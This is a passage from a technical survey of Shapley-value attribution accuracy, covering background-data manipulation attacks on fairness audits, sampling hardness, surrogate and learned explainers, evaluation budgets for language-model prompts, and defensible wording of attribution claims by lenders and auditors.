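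In the attack, the company samples the disadvantaged group honestly but draws the background rows with unequal weights. An optimization program chooses weights that shrink the sensitive feature's attribution while keeping the distribution of the model's outputs close to the original. The auditor, who already has the outputs for everyone in both groups, runs two statistical tests to check whether the supplied rows are a fair sample.

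A small example shows why such tests can fail. A model outputs 0.4 if two yes-or-no features are both 0, and 0.8 otherwise. The first feature is the sensitive one, and the input is (0, 0). With the background row (1, 0), the sensitive feature's Shapley value is −0.4. With the row (1, 1), it is −0.2, because the two features share the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 equally. If the population contains both rows equally often, the correct value is −0.3. A company that supplies only the row (1, 1) gets −0.2 instead, which makes the sensitive feature look less influential. No test on the outputs can detect this, since the model outputs 0.8 for both rows.

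Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 rows. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on the COMPAS (criminal reoffending) and Marketing (bank customers) data sets, and about 50% on Adult Income and Communities. The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. In one Adult Income example, the attack moved gender from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative.

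An earlier attack used a genetic algorithm to alter the background data, but the algorithm could generate unrealistic rows, and the tests detected the attack. The newer attack uses only real rows. It mainly targets a single sensitive feature, and Laberge and colleagues developed it only for interventional values. Sampling more orderings would not help the auditor, because the estimates would converge to the values for the biased sample.

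### Sampling the missing features for any coalition

Baseline values require no sampler, and interventional values require only background rows. Conditional values require draws of the missing features given the known ones, for any coalition the algorithm may evaluate.

When it is easy to draw the missing features given the known ones, sampling can succeed even if exact computation is intractable. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for naive Bayes distributions, in which all other features are independent given one class variable. This holds even if the model simply returns the class variable. The exact problem is hard because of the sum over coalitions, but drawing the missing features is easy. A program can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class given the known features, draw a class, and then draw each missing feature separately.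 Permutation sampling therefore gives an additive guarantee.

Exact Shapley values are also #P-hard to compute under the empirical distribution, in which the rows of a data set are the only possible inputs. This holds even though each v(S) can be computed in one pass through the data, by averaging the model's output over the rows that match the input on S.

For other distributions, even an additive guarantee can be infeasible. Let u₁, …, uₘ and w be fair coin tosses, and let G be a logical formula over the u's. Another feature, y, is 1 if w = 1 and G is true, or if w = 0 and every u is 1, and is 0 otherwise. Drawing complete rows is easy, because a program can toss the coins and compute y. The model returns w, and the input to explain has w = 0 and every other feature equal to 1.

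If G has no solution, y = 1 implies w = 0, so learning y lowers the expected output from 1/2 to 0 unless w is already known. Since w comes after y in half of all orders, the Shapley value of y is −1/4. If G has a solution, w is 1 with probability at least 1/2 when only y is known. The contribution of y to the empty coalition is at least 0 instead of −1/2, and no other contribution is lower than before. The Shapley value of y is therefore at least −1/4 + 1/(2n), where n = m + 2 is the number of features.

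An estimate with an additive error below 1/(4n) would be enough to decide whether G has a solution. So unless NP = RP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε can guarantee an additive error of ε for conditional values on every distribution that is easy to sample.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to draw from a conditional distribution. It draws complete rows and keeps those that match the input on S, so it fails when few rows match. The table is calculated for 100,000 rows with 20 independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The standard error is for a model whose output has a standard deviation of 0.5.

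| Known features | Expected matching rows | Chance that no row matches | Standard error of v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | almost 0 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 98 | almost 0 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 3 | 5% | about 0.3 |
| 17 | 0.8 | 47% | usually no estimate or one row |
| 19 | 0.2 | 83% | usually no estimate |

Permutation sampling can't avoid large coalitions because it visits every coalition size equally often. With 100 independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, finding a sample that matches 50 known values would take about 10¹⁵ draws on average. Continuous features may never match exactly.

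The program also needs a rule for coalitions that no row matches. Van den Broeck and colleagues follow the convention of setting v(S) to 0. If the input is not in the data, v(N) is then 0 instead of the model's output, so the attributions add up to minus the average output.

A learned model of the distribution can supply draws where the data have none, but it adds its own error. Lemma 2 of *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The lemma concerns small changes to the input, but its argument also applies to an inaccurate distribution. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the learned conditional distribution is within 0.05 of the true one in total variation distance for every coalition, each v(S) is wrong by at most 0.05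 and each Shapley value by at most 0.1.

A good fit to complete rows does not ensure accurate conditional distributions. Ten independent, fair yes-or-no features match a given input in one row out of 1,024, so a learned distribution can be within 0.001 of the true one overall and still be completely wrong about the other features in those rows.

### Replacing the original model

Some explanation methods replace the original model with a surrogate that needs less compute. If the two models' outputs differ by at most η on every possible input, their value functions also differ by at most η, and the 2η inequality applies. Lin and colleagues show that the filling rule determines where the models have to agree. For conditional values, agreement on realistic inputs is enough, because the rule fills in missing features only with combinations that can occur. Baseline and interventional values can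 combine features in ways that never occur in the data, so in general the models must also agree on unrealistic inputs.

Suppose a surrogate is within 0.01 of the original model on realistic inputs, and 30% of the inputs filled in for some coalition are unrealistic. With outputs between 0 and 1, the value of that coalition can be wrong by up to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307. If this is the worst coalition, the 2η inequality allows an error of 0.61 in a Shapley value, even though a test on realistic inputs would show errors of at most 0.01. Lin and colleagues recount that earlier researchers exploited the same difference between realistic and unrealistic inputs to modify models so that SHAP would not reveal their reliance on sensitive features, though conditional values can expose such features.

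Two models can give the same prediction for the input being explained but have different Shapley values. For the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the models f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁ both output 1 for the input and 0 for the reference. The baseline Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for f, but 1 and 0 for g.

Shin and colleagues prove that a widely used approximation can cause the same problem in Data Shapley. Its players are training examples, and v(S) measures how well a model performs after training on S alone. To avoid retraining a neural network for each coalition, some methods use kernel regression, which predicts from a matrix of similarities between examples. The Nyström method speeds this up by reconstructing the matrix from a random subset of examples.

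Their counterexample has two groups. With a million training examples, the small group has 100, half labelled +1 and half −1, and the other 999,900 are labelled 0. The similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups. If the Nyström method picks 100 examples at random, there is about a 99% chance that none comes from the small group. The approximate matrix then contains only zeros for that group.

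On the full training set, the labels +1 and −1 cancel, so the predictions from the exact and approximate matrices are both exactly 0. On smaller coalitions, the labels need not cancel. After training on a single +1 example with a regularization strength of 1, the exact method predicts 1/2 for one of the test points and the approximation predicts 1. Shin and colleagues prove that, as the data set grows, the Data Shapley values of all examples in the small group have errors of the same order as the values themselves. These values are on the order of one over the number of training examples, so the absolute errors shrink but the relative errors do not.

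They also prove a positive result. For a fixed regularization strength and bounded similarities, the error in every Data Shapley value is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1+\ln|N|}{|N|}\,\|K-L\|$$

where |N| is the number of training examples, K and L are the exact and approximate matrices, and ‖K − L‖ is the spectral norm of their difference. The bound follows from the size-dependent inequality, because the matrix error affects a coalition of s examples by an amount proportional to 1/s. Adding these amounts over all sizes gives the logarithm.

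Truncated eigendecomposition, an alternative to the Nyström method, keeps only the strongest components of the matrix. In the counterexample, two components reproduce the matrix exactly. Shin and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 film reviews with the language model BERT and found similar prediction errors. As the matrix approximation improved, the Data Shapley error fell with eigendecomposition, but with the Nyström method it sometimes stopped falling or even rose.

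### What learned explainers guarantee

A learned explainer is a neural network that estimates all the Shapley values in a single run, without sampling coalitions for each new input. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network with the regression loss behind KernelSHAP, averaged over many inputs, so training requires no exact Shapley values. The network outputs exact values if it reaches the global minimum of the loss, has enough training data, and is flexible enough to represent the solution. Nobody can normally verify that a trained network meets these conditions.

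FastSHAP can correct the total by spreading any discrepancy equally over the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the vector of estimates further from the true one. However, the individual values can still be wrong when the total is correct. If the true values are 0.4 and −0.1 and the network outputs 0.2 and 0.1, the total is already correct, so the correction changes nothing, even though the second value has the wrong sign.

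By default, FastSHAP also learns its value function by training a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from inputs with some features masked. A surrogate that minimizes its training loss gives the conditional value function, but one that has not reached the minimum adds an error of the kind that the 2η inequality covers. The explainer's estimates may then be close to the surrogate's Shapley values but still differ from those of the conditional value function.

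In tests on news, census and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Both methods used the same learned surrogate as the value function, so the comparison did not measure the surrogate's error. A user can make KernelSHAP more accurate by running it for longer, but the error of a learned explainer such as FastSHAP stays the same for a given input unless someone trains the network further.

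Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove a bound that doesn't require the global minimum. Let L be the explainer's expected loss and L* the loss that the exact Shapley values would achieve. If the estimates have the correct total,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\varphi-\varphi\|\le\sqrt{2H_{n-1}(L-L^*)}$$

where the average is over inputs and Hₙ₋₁ is the same harmonic sum as in the worst-case bound for Leverage SHAP. For an image with 196 patches and an excess loss L − L* of 0.001, the average length of the error vector is at most 0.108. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of images can have an error vector longer than 1.08. The bound cannot identify which images these are.

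L* measures how poorly an additive function fits the value function, as the misfit R does for KernelSHAP, so it is usually unknown. Replacing L* with zero gives a valid but weaker bound. If the loss itself is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.34, even if most of that loss comes from misfit that no explainer could remove.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) presents ViaSHAP, a network that both makes predictions and explains them. It outputs one attribution per feature and adds them up to make the prediction, before any final transformation such as a sigmoid. The attributions therefore always have the right total, even in an untrained network. They are exact Shapley values only at the global minimum of the Shapley loss, and training minimizes this loss together with a prediction loss, so the result may be a compromise between the two. In experiments,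 ViaSHAP's explanations were more accurate than FastSHAP's. But ViaSHAP explains only its own predictions, so a company that trained it to imitate an existing model would still have to account for the differences between the two models.

Conformal prediction can turn measured errors into a guarantee for a learned explainer. Suppose an analyst computes exact Shapley values for 99 calibration inputs not used in training and records the explainer's largest error on each. If a new input comes from the same distribution, the explainer's largest error on it is at most the 90th smallest of these 99 errors with probability at least 90%. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Bostrom and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to each feature's score. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström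 and Johansson, 2024) extended it to the similarity between a whole explanation and the exact one.

The 90% guarantee is an average over inputs and calibration samples. For a sampling method, δ limits the failure probability for each input separately, and repeating the calculation with new random draws can correct a failure. A learned explainer gives the same answer every time, and its failures may be concentrated in one group. If that group makes up 10% of applicants, the explainer could exceed the error limit for all of them and still meet the guarantee.

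## Sampling budgets for large models

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens (words or word pieces), and let v be the probability that a language model assigns to a certain answer. The Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is at most 1. If no token has a negative value, the average is at most 0.001. To distinguish a typical token from one with no effect, an analyst needs an additive error ε of about half that, 0.0005.

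### The cost of a 1,000-token prompt

Suppose the game is monotone, so that adding a token never lowers the probability. Every marginal contribution then lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 21.2 million orderings for δ = 0.05. Each ordering takes 1,000 model evaluations, for a total of about 21 billion.

Bernstein's inequality requires far fewer orderings, because the variance is limited in a monotone game. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so if a token's Shapley value is at most 0.001, the variance of its marginal contribution is below 0.001. For such tokens, 99,000 orderings, or about 100 million evaluations, are enough. The error can be larger for tokens with larger values, but it grows more slowly than the value. With the same sample, the error for a token with a value of 0.1 is at most 0.0044.

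If a placeholder replaces each missing token, every evaluation processes 1,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, one explanation would cost about $9,900 under Bernstein's bound and $2.1 million under Hoeffding's.

Real prompts are rarely monotone, because adding a word such as "not" can lower the probability of an answer. Contributions then range from −1 to 1, the number of orderings required by Hoeffding's inequality rises to 85 million, and the limit on the variance no longer holds. Li and colleagues' bound for unbiased KernelSHAP with the modified sampling distribution doesn't need monotonicity. It requires 37 million × ln(2/δ) evaluations to keep the root-mean-square error per token within 0.0005 with probability 1 − δ, which is 137 million for δ = 0.05. A few tokens may still have much larger errors.

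A tolerance of 0.05 requires far fewer orderings. In the monotone game, Hoeffding's bound requires 2,119, and Bernstein's requires 150 for tokens with a variance of at most 0.001. But this tolerance is 50 times the average effect, so the estimates cannot distinguish a typical token's effect from zero.

### Grouping tokens into sentences or documents

With fewer players, the average effect is larger and each ordering is shorter. If n players share a total effect of 1 in a monotone game, and ε is half the average effect, Hoeffding's bound comes to 2n³ ln(2n/δ) evaluations. Bernstein's bound, with a variance of 1/n, comes to about 9.3n² ln(2n/δ). The table divides the same prompt in three ways:

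| Players | ε | Evaluations, Hoeffding | Evaluations, Bernstein | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0005 | 21 billion | 99 million | 10³⁰¹ |
| 50 sentences | 0.01 | 1.9 million | 177,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 paragraphs | 0.05 | 12,000 | 5,600 | 1,024 |

For ten paragraphs, the cheapest method is to evaluate every coalition, which gives exact values.

Grouping tokens into sentences also changes the quantity being estimated. The Shapley value of a sentence averages over orders in which all its tokens arrive together, while token values also count orders in which they arrive separately. Suppose an answer has probability 1 if tokens a, b and c are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each token has a value of 1/3, so the values of a and b sum to 2/3. If a and b form one sentence and c another, each sentence has a value of 1/2. Only interactions among three or more tokens can make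 a sentence's value differ from the sum of its token values. When just two tokens interact, both calculations give the whole effect to one sentence if it contains both tokens, and otherwise split it equally between the two sentences.

An analyst who wants the total for a sentence's tokens can estimate that sum directly. Liu and colleagues do this for any group of players, and one sample of coalitions can serve many groups. In a monotone game, the contributions of a sentence's tokens in one ordering add up to a number between 0 and 1. Estimating the total for each of the 50 sentences therefore takes about 38,000 orderings under Hoeffding's bound, the same number as when the players are sentences. But each ordering takes 1,000 evaluations instead of 50, so using tokens as players requires 20 times as many evaluations.

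### Probabilities or log-probabilities

Many studies explain log-probabilities or related scores instead of probabilities. In a monotone game, this choice doesn't affect the Hoeffding budget. The output always lies between v(∅) and v(N), so two evaluations are enough to find its range, and limiting the error to half the average effect takes 21.2 million orderings whichever scale is used.

Without monotonicity, the analyst has to clip log-probabilities, because they have no lower limit. Suppose the analyst clips probabilities at 10⁻⁶ and the full prompt raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.9. Limiting the error to half the average effect then requires about 350 million orderings on the clipped logarithmic scale and 105 million on the probability scale.

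Using log probabilities instead of probabilities can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.01 with token a alone and 0.001 with token b alone. With a third token c added, it is 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b. The Shapley value of a minus that of b is the average of the differences in these two cases. It is −0.20 for probabilities, so b ranks higher, but +0.86 for natural logarithms, so a ranks higher. The ranking reverses because taking logarithms makes the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 larger than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

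### Random outputs, caching and batching

Some systems return a sampled answer without its probability. An analyst can score each answer as 1 or 0, and permutation sampling remains unbiased if every evaluation draws a fresh answer. But when the probability is near 1/2, the difference between two such scores has a variance of about 1/2. Bernstein's bound on the number of orderings then rises from 99,000 to 42 million, so access to the model's probabilities can lower the bound by a factor of more than 400.

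One form of caching stores the value of each coalition, which helps in small games but hardly at all with 1,000 tokens. Among 99,000 orderings, almost the only coalitions that recur are those with one or two tokens present or missing, and reusing their values saves about 0.2% of the evaluations. If outputs are random, reusing a stored value also keeps its random error in the estimate.

A program can instead store the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, since in most language models these don't depend on later tokens. When a token joins a coalition, the program only has to recompute from that token's position onwards. Over a complete ordering, this saves about half of the computation, because each position changes exactly once.

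Batching evaluations shortens the wait but doesn't reduce their number. The orderings in permutation sampling are independent, so they can all run in parallel. Adaptive methods allow less parallelism. *SkillShapley* (2026), which measures how much each step of a written procedure contributes to an AI agent's performance, picks one new coalition at a time, choosing the one that forms the most useful comparisons with stored results. This makes good use of a limited number of runs, but each choice depends on earlier results, so bounds for independent draws don't apply directly.

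### Methods that assume few interactions

Other methods reduce the budget by assuming that the value function has a simple structure. They often use its Fourier form, which writes v as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set T of features:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad \varphi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but if only a few hundred are large and they involve small sets, an algorithm can look for those alone.

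*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses an error-correcting code. It gives each feature a random 8-bit code and uses these codes to construct 256 coalitions. The Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these coalitions has 256 entries, each the sum of many coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most entries contain at most one large coefficient.

To identify the set T behind an entry, the algorithm switches some features on or off in all 256 coalitions and evaluates them again. Switching a single feature reverses the sign of the entry exactly when that feature belongs to T. Switching features in groups chosen by the code takes about 5 log₂ n rounds for sets of up to five features, compared with n rounds for testing them one at a time. The algorithm uses three independent sets of codes and subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other entries, which can reveal more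 coefficients. The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n evaluations, or about 38,000 for 1,000 features.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) add the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, so do some pairs among them. They checked this on functions that SPEX had learned for a sentiment model and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions, over 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. Boosted decision trees are good at learning functions with hierarchical interactions, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for random coalitions and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

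Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n evaluations for n features. For 100 features, that is 1,300 to 5,300, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. They report explanations as faithful as SPEX's with about a tenth of the evaluations. For 1,000 features, the same formula gives 20,000 to 80,000, so the advantage over the standard SPEX budget may disappear for long inputs.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of features to the additive function that KernelSHAP fits. After the fit, each feature receives its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every product that includes it. The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP already gives the same estimates as a fit with products of two features, so adding those products brings no benefit when sampling is paired. Improvement starts with products of three features, and a 1,000-token prompt has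 166 million of those. Fitting them all would take more than 166 million model evaluations, so for long prompts users can include only a small selection.

### What remains when the assumption fails

SPEX has no error bound. Kang and colleagues write that it "can fail" without sparsity, and they leave theoretical analysis to future work. Butler and colleagues describe the compressed-sensing theory behind their n log₂ n budget as a heuristic. In their simulations, the trees did worse on sparse functions that lacked a hierarchy. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the Shapley values of a fitted proxy can stay wrong even with unlimited evaluations if the proxy cannot represent v.

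They also tested a design by Zhou and colleagues that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths, with about 100 evaluations per feature:

| Estimator | Text, DistilBERT (14 tokens) | Image, vision transformer (16 patches) | Cancer data, boosted trees (30 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 120 | 110 |
| No interactions of five or more | 1,600 | 530 | 0.64 |
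| Tree proxy, uncorrected | 360 | 46 | 420 |
| Tree proxy, corrected | 31 | 10 | 300 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 4.2 |

The assumption worked very well for the boosted trees. It gave larger errors than plain permutation sampling on both neural networks, because interactions among many features mattered in those models.

PolySHAP's estimates become exact as the sample approaches all coalitions, whichever products the user includes. The Leverage SHAP theorem also applies to PolySHAP, with the number of terms replacing n and the polynomial's misfit replacing the additive misfit. However, the theorem requires leverage scores for the polynomial regression, which have no known closed form, so the experiments use the scores for the additive function instead.

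Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit boosted trees as a proxy for the model and then estimate the trees' error, as in regression adjustment. For a single Shapley value, the variance of such a correction is at most on the order of B² log n/m, where B is the proxy's largest error on any coalition, n is the number of features and m is the number of evaluations. This bound holds however poor the proxy is, but a better proxy reduces the number of evaluations needed. With 1,000 tokens as features, a standard error of 0.0005 requires about 28 million evaluations if B = 1 and 69,000 if B = 0.05, ignoring constants.

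The bound requires a correction sample separate from the one used to fit the trees, but Thies and colleagues use the same sample for both because doing so is more accurate in practice. For inputs with over 1,000 features, they also offer an uncorrected version that is faster but biased. Similarly, with fewer than 10 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of its tree proxy without the regression that makes it consistent.

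### A good fit on random coalitions can hide large errors

SPEX and ProxySPEX report faithfulness (R²), the share of the variation in v that the fitted function explains on random coalitions. R² does not measure error in the Shapley values. If each of 1,000 tokens is present with probability 1/2, over 99% of coalitions contain between 450 and 550 tokens, but the Shapley formula gives those sizes only about a tenth of the total weight.

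Suppose the word "not" raises the probability of an answer by 0.5, but only when at least 900 other tokens are present. This adds 0.05 to its Shapley value, 50 times the average effect in the monotone example. A test on 10,000 random coalitions would almost certainly include none that large, so a fitted function could miss the effect entirely and still have an R² of 1. Such a jump could not occur if the model had only low-order interactions, but the test cannot confirm that assumption for nearly complete prompts, which are closest to normal use.

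### Evaluation counts in current studies

Recent studies of language, retrieval and vision models mostly use between a few hundred and 100,000 evaluations per explanation:

| Study | Model or system | Players | Evaluations | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Language models | Up to about 1,000 words or sentences | About 38,000 for 1,000 players | None |
| Butler and colleagues | Language models and CLIP | 60–512 words, sentences or image patches | 700–37,000 | None |
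| Thies and colleagues | CLIP | 60–72 words and image patches | 1,000–100,000 | Order of magnitude, for the correction only |
| PolySHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues | Small text and image models | 9–16 tokens or patches | Up to 20,000 | Relative to an unknown misfit |
| *Shapley Context Pruning* | Network that scores retrieved sentences | About 10 sentences | 500 | Yes, plus the network's unknown error |

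Thies and colleagues estimated interactions between pairs of inputs to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, using Banzhaf weights instead of Shapley weights. Exact values were not available, so they judged explanations by how the output changed when they added or removed the highest-ranked inputs. In this test, the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

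Kang and colleagues explain the log-perplexity of a generated answer, and Butler and colleagues explain its perplexity. Both scores are based on the average log-probability per token and are unbounded, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply without clipping. Shapley Context Pruning can state a bound because its value function has a limited range. But evaluating all 1,024 coalitions of ten sentences would remove the sampling error with about twice the computation.

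With thousands of features, researchers can measure the true error only if the model's structure allows exact computation. Chen and colleagues therefore used a random forest to classify CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 features. The forest was right on only 46% of test images, but TreeSHAP could supply its exact Shapley values. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the exact vector, averaged over ten images:

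| Evaluations | Regression | Averaging | KernelSHAP (SHAP library) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.21 | 61.3 | 1.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 29.4 | 51,800 |
| 10,000 | 6.60 | 2.93 | 14.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Reporting zero for every feature would give an error of 1. All three estimators had larger errors with 10,000 evaluations or fewer. The regression's error rose before it fell, presumably because a fit with 3,072 unknowns is unstable when the sample is not much larger. At 100,000 evaluations, its error vector was still about half as long as the vector of exact values. Its estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.58 for KernelSHAP.

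Chen and colleagues also added features to an empty image in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. Increasing the number of evaluations from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the averaging estimator's squared error by a factor of ten but raised its score on this test only from 0.706 to 0.716. Such a test can therefore miss large errors in the estimated Shapley values.

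## What practitioners and auditors can claim

Most readers of an attribution report see sentences such as "a past default counted against the applicant", not error bounds. The evidence needed to support such a sentence depends on its wording. The examples below concern a lender whose model uses 20 features to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. The lender explains each decision using permutation sampling with 134,000 orderings. This gives at least a 95% probability that all 20 estimates for that decision are within 0.01 of the exact interventional Shapley values.

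### "Income contributed 0.12 ± 0.01"

This claim needs an additive guarantee, which the lender has. But ± has several common meanings. For example, if 0.01 is a standard error, an approximate 95% interval is ±0.02 for one feature chosen in advance, and ±0.03 if the intervals must cover all 20 features at once.

The guarantee also covers only one explanation at a time. If the lender explains 10,000 decisions, up to 500 explanations, on average, may contain an error above 0.01. To limit the chance of any such error in the batch to 5%, the lender would need 318,000 orderings per applicant.

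### "Accurate to 5%"

No efficient method can guarantee a bound on relative error in advance for every model, but the result of a run may support one. If the estimate is 0.12 ± 0.01, the exact value is at least 0.11, so the relative error is at most 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. To lower this bound to 5%, the lender needs a tolerance of 0.0057, which takes 409,000 orderings. For a feature with an estimate of 0.01, a 5% bound takes 59 million orderings.

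The lender can use a first run to choose the size of a second, as long as the second run draws fresh orderings and the claim is based only on that run. The report should also specify what the 5% is a percentage of, since some studies use the model's output or the length of the whole attribution vector instead of the feature's own Shapley value.

### "A past default counted against the applicant"

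Here the lender needs the correct sign, and a tolerance of 0.01 establishes it if the estimate is below −0.01. However, the sign can depend on the background data. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $40,000. If the background data contain all applicants, who earn $35,000 on average, income has a Shapley value of +0.05. If they contain only approved applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, the value is −0.10. Both values are exact, so the report has to specify the background data.

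Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, for example as a forecast of what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a model approves only people with a high income and no past default. An applicant who fails both conditions, compared with a reference who meets both, gets an attribution of −1/2 for each feature. But removing the default alone would not change the decision, because the income would still be too low.

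### "These are the four main reasons"

This claim needs a top-k guarantee for the most negative values. Suppose the five lowest estimates are −0.11, −0.08, −0.06, −0.031 and −0.024. The gap between the third and fourth is 0.029, more than twice the tolerance, so the first three features are the three most negative whenever the bound holds. The gap between the fourth and fifth is only 0.007, so either feature could be the fourth reason. If the lender has to name four, it can add that no omitted feature's value is more than 0.013 below that of a listed one.

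How features are grouped also affects the list. If a lender records debt in three columns worth −0.03 each, and four other features are worth −0.04 each, debt does not appear among the top four, although its columns add up to −0.09.

### "Gender had no effect"

An estimated Shapley value of zero never proves that a model ignores gender. Suppose a lender draws 10,000 orderings and gender contributes exactly 0 in every one. If gender had a nonzero contribution in 0.03% of all possible draws, a sample of this size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the Shapley value lies between −0.0003 and 0.0003. More orderings narrow this interval, but it always includes nonzero values. Even an exact Shapley value of zero would not prove that the model ignores gender, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

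Evidence about the model itself can prove that it ignores gender. If gender is not an input, its baseline and interventional values are zero for every applicant. The methods that compute certified intervals can also prove that gender has no effect for one applicant and one reference, if their bounds show that every marginal contribution is zero. Two inputs that differ only in gender but get different outputs are enough to show that the model uses gender. However, a model that ignores gender may still use features correlated with it, and the conditional rule can then give gender a nonzero value.

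The lender could word the five claims as follows:

| Common claim | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| Income contributed 0.12 ± 0.01 | "Compared with our applicants as a whole, income has an estimated Shapley value of 0.12. In at least 95% of runs, our method puts all 20 estimates within 0.01 of the exact values." |
| Accurate to 5% | "With 95% confidence, the estimate for income is within 5% of its exact Shapley value. We make no such claim for smaller values." |
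| A past default counted against the applicant | "Compared with our applicants as a whole, the past default has a negative Shapley value. Removing it might not have changed the decision." |
| These are the four main reasons | "The three features with the most negative values were A, B and C. The fourth was either D or E." |
| Gender had no effect | "Gender did not change the output in any of 10,000 sampled orderings. With 95% confidence, its Shapley value is between −0.0003 and 0.0003." |

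### What a report must disclose

A reader can check an error bound only if the report supplies everything that goes into it. The table lists these items, how each affects the lender's tolerance of 0.01, and where it appears in the ten-item checklist (R1 to R10) that Sarpong and Commey propose for attribution studies.

| Item | Effect on the lender's ±0.01 | Place in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The bound applies only to the filling rule used | R4 |
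| Background data | A fixed sample of 1,000 rows can add an error of up to 0.12 | R3 |
| Output scale and range | For outputs between 0 and 10, the bound is ±0.1 | R1 (scale only) |
| Estimator and number of evaluations | A quarter of the orderings gives ±0.02 | R5 and R7 |
| Tolerance ε | This is the ±0.01 itself | R7 |
| Failure probability δ | With δ = 0.1% instead of 5%, the bound is ±0.013 | Missing |
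| Number of features and explanations covered | ±0.0074 for one feature chosen in advance, ±0.015 for all features of 10,000 applicants | Missing |
| Stopping rule | If the lender stops at the tenth of a series of checks, the bound is ±0.013 | Missing, though R7 mentions convergence diagnostics |

A study could therefore follow the checklist and still omit information readers need to verify its bound. The checklist goes further in other respects, asking for the grouping of features, tests of whether the attributions depend on what the model has learned, and known weaknesses of the method. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

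An error statement should cover the background data. In one example, exact attributions for a credit-risk model with 14 features, computed with 1,000 reference samples, are reported as having "no sampling error". But if those samples were drawn at random from a larger population, the attributions are guaranteed only to within ±0.11, with 95% confidence.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score instead of a list of disclosures. The score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation after small changes to the input, the model or the data. It tests for instability that can affect even exact Shapley values. With an ordinary distance measure, though, the score depends on the units. An average change of 0.1 in probability gives 0.91, but expressing it as 10 percentage points gives 0.09. Sampling error also adds to Δ,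 so a low score may only mean that the explanations used too few orderings.

### Two honest runs that disagree

An auditor who can query the model can estimate the Shapley values independently. Suppose the auditor uses a quarter of the lender's orderings, about 33,400, and therefore has a tolerance of 0.02. Both use the same value function and background data, and they get these results for a rejected applicant:

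| Feature | Lender (±0.01) | Auditor (±0.02) | Values consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.120 | −0.099 | −0.119 to −0.110 |
| Past default | −0.112 | −0.118 | −0.122 to −0.102 |

The lender's estimates rank income as the main reason for the rejection, while the auditor's rank the past default first. Neither run establishes which has the larger Shapley value, because the gap between the two estimates in each run is less than twice that run's error tolerance.

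The two estimates of income differ by 0.021. If both error bounds hold, the largest possible gap is

$$|\hat\varphi_A-\hat\varphi_B|\le|\hat\varphi_A-\varphi|+|\varphi-\hat\varphi_B|\le\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B=0.03$$

Each bound fails with probability at most 5%, so this holds for all 20 features with probability at least 90%. If the runs are independent, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference gives a stricter limit of √(ε_A² + ε_B²), or 0.022, with probability at least 95%. The observed gap is within both limits. A gap of 0.025 could occur without either bound failing, but at most 5% of pairs of runs carried out as reported would produce one that large for at least one feature.

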